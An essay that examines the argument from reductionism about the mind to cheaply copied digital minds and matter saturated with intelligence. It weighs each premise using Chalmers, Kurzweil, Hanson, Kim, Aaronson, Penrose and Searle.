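# From reductionism about the mind to mass-produced minds and matter filled with intelligence

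## The argument and its premises

Reductionism about the mind is the view that mental processes consist entirely of the workings of physical parts, such as nerve cells and their molecules, and that these workings determine everything about the mental processes. On this view, remembering a name is something cells do, much as digestion is. The rival view, dualism, holds that a mind involves something non-physical. It still has able defenders, but they are a minority among philosophers.

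A handful of inventors, computer scientists and philosophers argue that if a mind is a physical mechanism, engineers could build one out of something other than flesh. Once they had a mind that ran on a computer, they could copy it like any other program, for roughly the price of another computer. Workers who cost that little and need no childhood would be worth having in enormous numbers. They could run the mines and chip factories that produce more computers, so their numbers could grow without human labor, and there is plenty of rock and sunlight to supply the materials and energy. Because this sort of growth compounds, these thinkers conclude that most of the matter and energy nearby will soon be used to run minds unless somebody stops it.

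Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Mental processes are physical processes.
2. Manufactured matter can have the same organisation as those processes.
3. Once one such mind exists, each further one costs little beyond hardware and electricity (its copy cost).
4. Minds that cheap are worth making in great numbers.
5. Machines can multiply the machinery that runs minds, quickly and without human labour.
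6. The available matter and energy leave room for vastly more minds than exist now.
7. Nobody stops the process.

The conclusion is that local matter (whatever a civilisation can reach without travelling to other stars) will soon fill with intelligence. This end state is usually called saturation, meaning that most of the usable matter or energy in a region runs minds.

Reductionism supplies only the first of the argument's seven premises, and a person can accept it and reject any of the other six. Even if each premise seems plausible, all seven may be unlikely to be true together. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all seven together a chance of about 48%. At 80% each, the chance would be about 21%.

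Whether "soon" is right depends almost entirely on the doubling time in premise 5, which is how long a growing stock of machines takes to double. A million tonnes of machinery would match the mass of the Earth after about 52 doublings. That would take about half a century at one doubling a year, or about 1,300 years at one every 25 years, which is closer to how fast economies grow now. Real growth would surely slow before it used up the planet, but the comparison shows how much the timing depends on the rate.

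### What the terms commit anyone to

Philosophers often use "reductionism" more narrowly, for the claim that each kind of mental state is identical with one kind of physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes Hilary Putnam's 1967 objection to that claim. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, so the claim requires a single physical-chemical state that they all share whenever they hurt. That is unlikely, given what biologists know about their nervous systems. The saturation argument doesn't need the narrow claim, and Putnam's objection supports it, because if very different nervous systems can produce the same mental state, the exact material may matter less than the arrangement.

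Reductionism about the mind raises the question of how an arrangement of parts could do anything mental at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Angry Atoms* argues that "neurons process information" explains very little, and offers a chess program as a better answer. The program lists each move it could make, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the furthest positions by some crude rule, such as counting pieces, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option, to find the move to make now. Each step is mechanical, but together the steps amount to planning. Chess is a small part of what minds do, so the example leaves nearly everything else to explain, but it does show how a mechanism can do something people would call thinking.

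What the program and a brain both have is a functional organisation: a pattern of causes and effects among parts, described apart from what the parts consist of. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the notion an exact form. To specify an organisation, according to Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, one states

- how many components there are,
- which states each component can be in, and
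- how each component's next state, and the system's output, depend on the previous states of all the components and on the input.

Nothing in the list mentions carbon or silicon, but the level of detail matters. A description of a brain as two interacting hemispheres would be true but nearly useless. Chalmers picks a level fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and thinks that the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough for a brain.

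Substrate independence is the further claim that the same mind can run on different materials if the functional organisation stays the same. Authors differ over what "mind" covers. Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, applies the claim to conscious experience and takes it as given, though he admits it is somewhat controversial. The philosopher Paul Thagard, in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, applies it to thinking and rejects it, because real information processing takes energy and the amount depends on the material. His objection bears on premise 3 as well as premise 2, since electricity is a large part of the cost of a copy.

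In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) treat substrate flexibility as a matter of degree, which seems the more useful way to think about it. A cup can be made of glass or ceramic, but not air. The more precisely we specify a thing, the fewer materials we can make it from. They grant critics that an exact duplicate of human cognitive function is probably impossible in a very different material, but argue that minds quite unlike ours could exist in one. For premise 2, this means that a brain emulation (software that models a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would) is a far harder target than a machine that can do a person's work by any means.

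From here on, "mind" has the easier sense of a system that can do the cognitive work a person does, whether or not it is conscious. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, similarly measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them. This is the right choice for a claim about where matter goes, because a mining robot digs up as much rock whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness does matter a great deal to whether anybody should welcome the result.

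The choice makes premise 1 unnecessary to the argument, though. A dualist who believes that the machine has no conscious experience can still agree that it designs chips and keeps accounts, and everything from premise 3 onwards still follows. Reductionism becomes a reason to expect that capable machines are possible, and it mattered most before any existed.

### Kurzweil's forecast

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil states the conclusion most boldly. In a talk, *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), he predicted that intelligence would "completely saturate our corner of the universe, the earth and solar system" in the 22nd century. In an interview, *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), he said that we will convert most of the nearby matter and energy into processes "for running intelligence". *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presents this as the last of six epochs in a history of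 evolution that begins with atoms.

The argument in the 2002 talk starts from computing power. Kurzweil put the total for all human brains at about 10^26 calculations per second and treated it as fixed. Machine computation was then millions of times smaller but growing at least a thousandfold per decade, and he predicted it would overtake the human total in the 2020s. The software would come partly from reverse-engineering the brain, which he expected within 25 years, and much of the rest would come from copying what other machines had already learned. His own team had spent years training a speech recogniser, which any other computer could then load.

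According to Kurzweil, intelligence can grow "in," by computing with finer and finer structures, or "out," by using more matter. He expected inward growth to meet a barrier somewhere below the scale of molecules, which would push further growth outward.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits how fast intelligence can spread. Kurzweil said the spread will be slow if nothing can travel faster than light and there are no shortcuts such as wormholes. If there are shortcuts, he predicted that intelligence would fill the whole universe in 300 years. Thousandfold growth per decade for thirty decades gives a factor of 10^90, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe holds about 10^90 bits. Kurzweil called the faster-than-light part a conjecture, and it seems to be little more than a trend extended until it reaches a large number. His forecast for the solar system does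 not depend on faster-than-light travel, since light crosses the orbit of Neptune in about eight hours.

The local forecast has a different weakness. Kurzweil said that the 22nd-century date follows "if you do the math", but he did not give the calculation, and the trend he relied on was mostly growth in how much computing a given amount of matter can do. A chip a thousand times as powerful as an older one need not contain any more matter, so chips could keep improving for a century while very little rock was turned into computers. Filling the solar system with computers would also require physical industry to multiply, and in the talk Kurzweil said little about this beyond remarking that factories make more chips every year. He also expected the hardware too early. In 2003 he predicted efficient computing with three-dimensional molecular structures in about twelve years, but the industry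 still builds its processors in silicon.

### An argument in several hands

Kurzweil comes closer than most to stating the full chain. Other authors state parts of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, had already pictured the inhabited universe turned into one great computer network. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, reasons from copying to a population that outgrows the solar system in search of energy and metal, which covers premises 3 to 6. Karnofsky credits much of this to Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em* and says he knows of no other compact account. He also assumes that the copies are conscious and have human rights, which the argument itself does not require.

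Bostrom assumes premise 2 and argues for premise 6, describing planets converted into computers. But he treats premise 4 as an open question, at least for one use of computing power. One of the three possibilities in his paper is that advanced civilisations run hardly any simulations of people like their ancestors, although they easily could.

More recently, the physicist Damon Binder has worked on the later premises. His *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses government production statistics to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machinery. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he also explains why scarce raw materials are no hard barrier and why competition makes restraint unstable. He assumes machines that can do all the work, so his work offers no support for the early premises.

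An argument put together like this can fail in the steps that connect its premises, which no single author has had to defend. For example, an economy that doubles every year could spend its output on houses, on spacecraft, or entirely on more steelworks. Under premise 5 it could run a vast number of minds, but only premise 4 explains why it would.

### Why this is not Good's intelligence explosion

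The saturation argument differs from the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in that it concerns the number of minds rather than how clever each one is. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

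Chalmers distinguishes several such ideas. Besides Good's explosion, he describes a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and then think faster on them. In a footnote, he also mentions a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, an idea he finds in a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff. The saturation argument is a version of this last idea, extended from researchers to workers of every kind.

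Suppose a company has software exactly as able as a good human engineer, and never improves it. It runs a million copies, which operate factories that build more factories and computers, and the number of copies doubles every year. After thirty years there are about 10^15 of them. Now suppose instead that a government keeps a single system and lets it repeatedly redesign itself on the same hardware. After thirty years it may be far more intelligent than any human, but there is still only one of it, and it uses no more matter than at the start. A population explosion and Good's intelligence explosion can therefore each happen without the other.

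Economists draw much the same distinction. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which production is fully automated, so machines can replicate themselves, and models in which research is fully automated, so machines can improve themselves. Across the models, automating production alone raises the growth rate dramatically. Automating research speeds up this change but may not bring it about unless production is automated too. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) also considers the first case, automated production. It assumes no new technologies and no self-improvement to superintelligence, and still concludes that physical output would double about once a year.

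The two explosions would probably speed each other up, since cleverer designers should find quicker ways to build factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that the intelligence explosion will come first and the industrial one will follow more slowly, because physical work is harder to automate than desk work. But the evidence for each is independent. If AI research hit steeply diminishing returns, Good's prediction would be much less likely to come true, but the company in the example could still keep doubling.

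### Which evidence can test which premise

Philosophical argument bears on premises 1 and 2, where much of the dispute is about what a physical account of thought has to explain and whether it matters what a mind is made of. Brain research tests the demanding form of premise 2, that a particular brain can be rebuilt. AI systems already in use test the easier form, that a machine can do a person's job, and provide the most direct figures for the cost of copying in premise 3. Economic models address premise 4 by calculating what an extra mind is worth when there are already a great many.

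Premise 5 depends on production data about how much steel, power, machinery and time it takes to make more of the same. Physical calculation sets the ceiling in premise 6. The evidence for premise 7 is about people, or whoever is in charge by then. Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his version of Good's argument, and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention among the possible defeaters. Disinclination could also defeat premise 4.

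Astronomy can test the seven premises only together. If other civilisations exist and the process usually runs to its end, some of them should have filled the matter around them with intelligence long ago, and a telescope might detect that.

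## Philosophical arguments that a mind can be built and copied

Getting from "minds are physical" to "minds can be mass-produced" takes three steps. A mind has to be something people could build, people have to find out how to build it, and they have to be able to copy the result. Copying is trivial for ordinary software, such as a chess program. But trainers who know how to produce a guide dog still have to raise and teach each one from the start.

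### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers gives an unusually explicit argument for the first two steps in *The Singularity*. It concerns AI of human level, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average person:

- (a) The human brain is a machine.
- (b) Within centuries, people will be able to emulate that machine.
- (c) An emulation of it would be an AI of human level.
- (d) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI of human level within centuries.

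Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine, and he sees no reason to think the brain is different. He supports premise (b) partly by arguing that a computer can in principle simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating all of a machine's processes is one way to emulate it. He also points out that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no sign of a limit. Premise (c) is nearly true by definition, because an emulation behaves roughly like the original and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

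The "defeaters" in the conclusion, such as disaster or disinclination, are things that stop intelligent beings from using a capacity they have. Prinz (2013) objects that human life may end long before the machines arrive. Chalmers, in a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, accepts a conclusion that holds only if there are no defeaters. That is enough for his purposes, but the saturation argument is a prediction about what will actually happen, so anyone who uses (d) in it has to argue separately that no defeater will occur.

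The best-known philosophical objections to AI each target one of these premises. J. R. Lucas attacked (a) using Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas thought that people can see the truth of such statements and therefore outdo any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose attacked (b). Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules, and Penrose argued that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

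Chalmers thinks all these arguments fail, but he also replies that even if Dreyfus and Penrose are right, an AI need not be a conventional computer. On Penrose's view, the brain is still a mechanism that exploits certain quantum processes, and engineers could build another mechanism that does the same. Chalmers gives a similar reply to Selmer Bringsjord, one of the commentators, who argued that human minds can do things no ordinary computer can. If brains do these things naturally, then nature contains processes that make them possible, and engineers can try to use those processes.

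John Searle and Ned Block attack (c), arguing that an emulation might behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Their objection concerns consciousness and understanding and doesn't challenge the machine's capacity for work. Three other commentators worry that an AI would lack human understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answers that builders can supply whatever intelligence turns out to need, for instance by giving the AI a robot body and companions, or by simulating its surroundings as well as its brain. He admits that this would cost more.

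Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is a strong form of dualism, which holds that something non-physical steers the brain and cannot be emulated or manufactured. He finds little evidence for this view but does not consider the question entirely settled.

Chalmers's second argument for AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, the few beings who ask about it will find that it evolved on their own planet, so its evolution on Earth is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Octopuses support the argument a little, because their intelligence evolved separately from that of mammals. Still, Chalmers now thinks it best to rely mainly on the argument from emulation and give the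 evolutionary argument a secondary role.

### One kind of mind, many materials

An emulation moves a mind from cells to silicon. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" when they discuss whether mental states can survive such a move. A kind of mental state is multiply realisable if different kinds of physical state can each amount to it.

Putnam's examples of creatures in pain started with mammals and octopuses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds silicon androids and Martians full of green slime. The imaginary cases can show at most what is conceivable. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether a kind has several physical forms is mostly a question for science: memory probably can take several, but water is always H2O. The octopus is a real case, but it still thinks with nerve cells. John Bickle stresses that neuroscientists routinely assume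 that mechanisms carry over from one species to another, which would be reckless if nervous systems differed radically. So biology gives good evidence that minds can work with somewhat different neural wiring but much weaker evidence that they can run on silicon, and direct evidence on that question has to come from machines.

Multiple realisability is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a mind, but it raises a puzzle about reductionism. A reader of *Angry Atoms* observed in a comment that a program that finds prime numbers is the same program whether it runs on an Intel chip or on suitably arranged tinkertoys. If a mind is like that, and the things that can run it have nothing physical in common, it is unclear what reducing it to physics achieves.

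Jerry Fodor had published an academic version of this worry in 1974. He separated the claim that every particular mental event is a physical event from the claim that every *kind* of mental event matches some kind of physical event. When two people believe that it is raining, the events in their brains can both be physical even if they are quite different. Fodor argued against the second claim. Across all possible creatures, the only physical match for a belief would be a long list (this state in humans, or that one in octopuses, or another in Martians), and such a list is very unlikely to appear in a law of physics.

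The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn added that a purely physical description would miss real regularities. In his example, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and wants to do can predict the next digit. A physiologist could trace the nerve signals in that one pedestrian but would miss the rule that covers everyone who calls for help. People can learn the number and notice an emergency in many physically different ways, so no single physical description fits them all.

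Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, answers that reduction can go one type of body at a time. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Philosophers of science still treat temperature as a textbook reduction. In the same way, human pain might reduce to one neural state and reptile pain to another. Kim says that a functionalist should answer that all pains need share only a pattern of connections, which consists of what causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states.

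Kim later developed a doctrine of functional reduction, which Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, calls the final pillar of Kim's metaphysics. One first defines a mental state by its job, then finds the physical state that does that job in a particular kind of system, and finally explains how. Remembering a phone number, for instance, is a state that results from hearing the number and later lets someone dial it. Altered connections between nerve cells do that job in a person, and stored electric charge does it in a phone. The two physical explanations have only the job description in common.

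This seems a good enough answer to the puzzle about tinkertoys. The program is not an extra ingredient, just as "being a mousetrap" is not an ingredient of mousetraps.

Kim's paper also contains a remark about design that matters more for premise 2. To build a system with a certain psychology, engineers have to specify, for each mental state, a physical state that occurs in their system when, and only when, the mental state does. Otherwise they cannot control when the mental state occurs. So they need a reduction that works for their own hardware, but it doesn't have to work for other things with minds, such as octopuses.

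Kim compares mental kinds to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of green jade ever examined had been jadeite, those samples would be no evidence about the colour of nephrite. Likewise, a law such as "sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety" might hold for humans but not for Martians, whose brains are wired differently. Kim concluded that multiply realisable mental kinds are not proper scientific kinds, which McClamrock disputes in *Emergence Unscathed*. Whoever is right, findings about one kind of mind may not hold for a mind that is built differently. The fact that human workers get bored, want children or resent their employers is weak evidence that artificial workers who are equally good at the job would do so too. Premises 4 and 7 both depend on what such workers, or their owners, would want.

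### How little reductionism the argument needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes non-reductive physicalism as probably still the most popular position on mind and body in English-speaking philosophy. Its supporters hold that everything is physical but that psychology does not reduce to any physical science. They generally do not object to the idea of machine minds, and a suitably programmed computer is a standard example in their arguments against reduction. The dispute is partly about what "reduction" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains that some reductionists think reduction never required identities between mental and physical kinds.

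Chalmers makes the emulation argument even though he rejects reductionism about consciousness. As a property dualist, he thinks conscious experience is a feature of the world beyond its physical features. But he expects that, in our world, a machine that duplicated a brain's internal computational structure would also duplicate the important inner aspects of the mind.

Putnam eventually tied mental states even less closely to the brain than the functionalists did. By 1988 he was arguing that systems in different computational states can share the same mental state, which counts against defining mental states by computation. This is also encouraging for someone who only wants a machine to do a person's job, because it suggests that quite different programs could do the job.

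Premise 2 therefore depends on only one claim from the philosophy of mind, that builders can reproduce or replace whatever produces intelligent behaviour. Type-identity theorists, Fodor, Chalmers and even Penrose can accept this. The main opponents are dualists who think that a non-physical mind moves the body and that no artificial process could replace that mind.

### Porting a brain without understanding it

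Something can be possible to build even if nobody ever learns how, so the in-principle support for Chalmers's (b) doesn't help much here. A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms, and simulations of molecules typically advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. Simulating a brain atom by atom would therefore take about 10^41 atomic updates for each second of thought. The 1994 essay that introduced many readers to the economics of uploading assumed that 10^15 instructions per second would be enough to run a brain. If it takes 10^26 times as many, premise 3 is hopeless. Emulation is useful only if builders can ignore almost all of the detail.

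In that essay, the economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argues that they can. He imagines dividing the brain into small units, which might be synapses, whole cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has a limited number of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. What builders need is a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes in response to its interactions. Hanson claims that such a model should exist, though it may be hard to find, and gives three reasons:

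- Ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite, so a small unit does not have endless relevant detail.
- They are also local. A unit responds to what reaches it, so a modeller can study it without studying the whole brain.
- Brain states are stable against small disturbances, so small errors in the model should not wreck the result.

Next, builders take apart a real brain, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the combined model on a computer. The model should show the same general behaviour as the brain even if it gets many details wrong. Hanson compares this to "porting" software, or moving it to a new type of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works if he understands the language it is written in. For a brain, understanding the language means understanding how its small units behave.

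The argument depends mostly on the stability claim about brains. Physics does not guarantee this stability, since many finite and local systems, such as the weather, magnify small errors enormously. Everyday evidence supports the claim, though, as people stay recognisably themselves through fevers, coffee and knocks on the head. Some magnification of errors would also be harmless. A good weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Oslo a year from now, but it still produces realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated accountant whose thoughts soon diverge from the original's may still do the accounts. Hanson admits that early attempts could go badly, and expects that models that miss something important, such as how hormones regulate emotions, would probably go mad.

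Penrose's theory would undermine the argument, because it gives non-local effects from quantum gravity a role in the brain. Hanson dismisses this in a footnote as extremely unlikely. The argument also has a more practical gap, because finiteness and locality ensure at best that a good model exists, not that anyone can measure the state of every unit in a particular brain. Hanson asks the reader to imagine that people have learned to do so.

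If porting works, people could build a mind without first fully understanding one. Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's commentators, argues that designing a mind better than our own would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replies that brute-force emulation could come first and the theory later, once scientists had an emulation to experiment on. In what he calls a seat-of-the-pants estimate, people can simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third century for bodies and surroundings.

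That schedule is for emulation and gives little indication of when machines will be able to do a person's work by other means. Hanson explicitly assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would be harder than copying a brain. Developers instead produced the AI systems now in use by machine learning, which Chalmers lists as a separate route. But these systems support one part of Hanson's case, since their developers built them without understanding in any detail how the finished systems work.

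### Why physicalism was never enough

Good's intelligence explosion does not seem to follow easily from physicalism and continued scientific progress. One could argue that if human intelligence comes from a mechanism, scientists will eventually understand the mechanism and be able to improve on it. But Democritus and the other Greek atomists were already materialists in the fifth century BC. If the inference were that easy, they could have predicted intelligent machines about 2,400 years ago.

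The atomists had no good grounds for this inference, because it relies on science continuing to succeed and they had no record of success to extrapolate from. They could not even test whether atoms existed. Aristotle had a respectable argument against the empty space that atoms were supposed to move in. He argued that a stone falls faster through air than through water, and faster through water than through honey, so in a medium with no density it would fall infinitely fast, which is impossible. Given what people knew, atomism was one clever guess among several.

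The atomists also lacked the idea of a computer. Much later, materialists still thought of nerves as much like a system of pipes that pumped fluid to the muscles. Nobody would conclude from looking at a pump that a better one could think or redesign itself. *Angry Atoms* asks readers to imagine a hunter-gatherer who hears that anger consists of tiny billiard balls. Billiard balls push things, but an angry person may insult somebody behind their back or put scorpions in their tent. The hunter-gatherer would be right to find the explanation empty, because it doesn't explain how pushes could produce a plan to hurt someone. Explaining that takes specific ideas about computation, which people had to discover.

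A modern physicalist has those ideas and a few centuries of scientific success to go on, but these don't establish that people can build a mind. The laws of physics permit minds, apparently including minds far more capable than ours. They also permit travel to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, but nobody concludes from this that people will soon go there. The cost and difficulty may be too great. What creatures like us can work out and find the resources to do may be much less than what physics allows, and philosophy can't determine how much less. Chalmers touches on this problem in a footnote, saying that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity.

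The comparison with Andromeda is too pessimistic in one respect, because billions of human brains already exist, while there is no known case of intergalactic travel. Each brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so a mind does not need much matter or energy. Learning to build one artificially could still take a lot of resources. This was a strong reason for doubt when machines could do little of what people do, but it has weakened with each new kind of mental work that machines can do.

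### Buildable minds that nobody could copy

None of this supports premise 3. A couple who have a child have produced a new mind, but they can't produce a second one with the same education. Copying a mind requires reading out its current state and writing it into a second machine that is similar enough to the first for the state to work in both.

Digital computers meet these conditions because engineers designed them to. A file is a string of zeros and ones, each stored as a physical quantity such as a voltage. The circuitry only has to sort each quantity into "high" or "low", so reading the file removes small errors. Reading also leaves the original intact, and a copy of a copy is as good as the first, whereas each generation of cassette tape copies adds some hiss.

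Hanson saw that copying needs a separate assumption, that builders will give uploaded brains extra wiring so that anyone with access can cheaply "read out" the current state and "write in" another. This would allow backups, and also copies that start out identical and diverge as they have different experiences. But some owners might decide against the wiring. Hanson points out that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates could end up with millions of enslaved duplicates, and suggests that uploads might protect themselves with skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in.

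In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) treats it as an open scientific question whether anyone could scan a brain well enough to copy it. Nobody designed the human brain to have its contents read out. Aaronson calls people who believe in uploading "scientific conservatives", which fits because they are betting that no unexpected physics will prevent it.

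One possible surprise is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics. Aaronson, in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, explains that quantum information can move from place to place, or even teleport, but that nobody can copy it the way a fax machine copies a page. The proof uses the overlap, *s*, between two quantum states, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement could tell them apart with certainty. An isolated quantum process never changes overlaps. A perfect copier would turn one system in a given state into two systems in that state, and the overlap between two such pairs is *s* × *s*. The copier can therefore work only if *s* = *s*², so *s* must be 0 or 1.

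A single machine can therefore make perfect copies only of states that are completely distinguishable. The zeros and ones in a computer file are like that, but quantum states in general are not. If what a person knows and can do depended on the exact quantum state of the brain, nobody could duplicate the person by scanning the brain.

That condition is far from certain. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* observes that the significance of Aaronson's idea depends on how strongly quantum effects operate in the brain. The theorem also rules out only perfect copies, and a rough copy would be enough for work such as accounting. If Hanson is right that brains are stable against small disturbances, a scan could miss the quantum details and still capture the skills. The imperfections would matter more to someone who hopes to survive as an upload.

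Aaronson's view may even support premise 3. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he suggests that whatever is special about humans may be that nobody can clone, predict or rewind our minds, whereas people can copy, back up and restart digital programs at will. So even if biological brains cannot be copied, a mind that ran on an ordinary computer from the start would still be copyable. An emulation would face the obstacle to copying only once, during the original scan, and after that people could copy it like any other file.

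People might be able to build other kinds of minds but not copy them. Biologists might grow one from nerve cells. Engineers might make a chip that learns by physically altering its own components, which all differ slightly, so that what one chip has learned would be useless in another. If Penrose is right, builders would have to do as Chalmers suggests and make a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain. Premise 2 would then still hold, but premise 3 might fail, since the no-cloning theorem could apply to the device too.

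Minds of these kinds could still multiply, though more slowly. If each new mind needed five years of teaching, and each existing mind taught one student at a time, the population would double every five years at best. With ten students per teacher, it would double about every year and a half. The larger difference is in cost, because every new mind would need its own education as well as its own hardware, whereas a digital mind needs to be educated only once, however many copies are made.

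## Philosophical objections about consciousness and identity

If a digital mind has to be educated only once, copies of it could supply minds for a whole planet. Several philosophers and scientists doubt that such machines would be minds in the full sense. They think a computer would not understand or feel anything, however well it did its work. Others object that a copy of a person would be a different person.

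How much these objections weaken the argument depends on which version of saturation it is meant to support. In the capacity version, nearby matter ends up running systems that do cognitive work. In the experience version, those systems are also conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. Almost none of the famous objections challenge the capacity version, and Roger Penrose's is the main exception.

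### Penrose on what programs cannot work out

Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and more carefully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that mathematicians can understand things that no computer program could work out. The later version concerns computations that never stop. A program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever, and anyone who knows some arithmetic can see why. Suppose that A is a program containing every reliable method mathematicians have for recognising such cases. Given a program and an input, A halts only if that program would run forever on that input. Penrose then reasons roughly as follows:

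1. Number all the programs that take a single number as input.
2. Asking A about program *n* running on input *n* is a task that depends only on *n*, so some program on the list does exactly this. Call it program *k*.
3. Now ask A about program *k* running on input *k*. This is the same computation as program *k* running on input *k*.
4. If the computation halted, A would have shown that it never halts. A is reliable, so that can't happen, and the computation runs forever.
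5. A mathematician who follows these steps knows that the computation runs forever, but A will never report it.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not rely on A, or on any other program that they could know to be reliable.

The weak point is "could know", because the steps prove something only to a person who already knows that A is reliable. A program that reproduced everything a mathematician does might be billions of lines long, perhaps too long for anyone to check. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that matched them exactly would too, and step 4 would fail. People may therefore run on a program whose reliability they can't prove, which doesn't seem especially surprising.

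If Penrose is nevertheless right, both versions of saturation are weakened. Chalmers (2014) grants in *Mind Uploading* that if the behaviour of neurons is not computable, no program can duplicate the brain's functional organisation. Ordinary computers would then do worse than people at any work that requires non-computable processes. That might be very little work, though, since no job requires deciding whether program *k* halts, and some computers already do original mathematics without such processes.

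Ordinary quantum computing would not supply non-computable abilities either, because a quantum computer solves some computable problems faster but can't solve non-computable ones. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, adds that quantum computers can factor large numbers quickly, which people do poorly. If brains do use some stranger process, engineers could try to build it into a machine, as Chalmers has suggested.

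### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

In a 1980 paper, John Searle used the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions, and he assembles replies by following the rules, which mention only the shapes of the characters. The replies read like a native speaker's, but Searle doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the same program also only matches shapes by rule, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

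The usual answer is that Searle is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that if he memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can still say that his head would then contain two minds, one of which speaks Chinese. That sounds bizarre, but a man carrying out billions of rules from memory is bizarre too, and intuitions about him are probably unreliable.

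The Chinese room argument doesn't refute the capacity version. Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would, so he can't use the argument to show that the room couldn't do some job.

Searle's other well-known point is that simulation is not duplication. A simulated fire burns nothing down, he argues, so we shouldn't expect a simulated brain to produce a real mind. Chalmers answers that this depends on the property being simulated. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends on organisation, which a good simulation preserves. Cognitive work is plainly like computing in this respect, since a simulated accountant's sums are real sums. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like computing or more like wetness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From cacophony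 to hierarchy* that Searle assumes an answer to that question without settling it.

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computing with symbols is not a physical process in its own right. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and there are no 0s and 1s until someone decides which voltages count as which. Lerchner thinks that whoever makes this decision must already have experiences, so computation can't be the source of experience. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical makeup, but never because of its program.

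"Mechanistic" computationalists say that a system computes when its parts respond to the right kinds of physical difference, whether or not anyone interprets the result. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner, replies that this is still an abstraction, and that someone has to say which physical systems belong in the same class.

The reply seems too strong. A transistor switches when the voltage passes a threshold, and the next transistor responds, whether or not anyone is watching. Engineers chose to call the result a "1", but the pattern of causes and effects doesn't depend on the name. Describing a neuron as "firing" or "silent" also ignores a lot of continuous variation, yet few people would conclude that neurons need someone to label their states before they can do anything. The causal pattern still might not be enough for experience.

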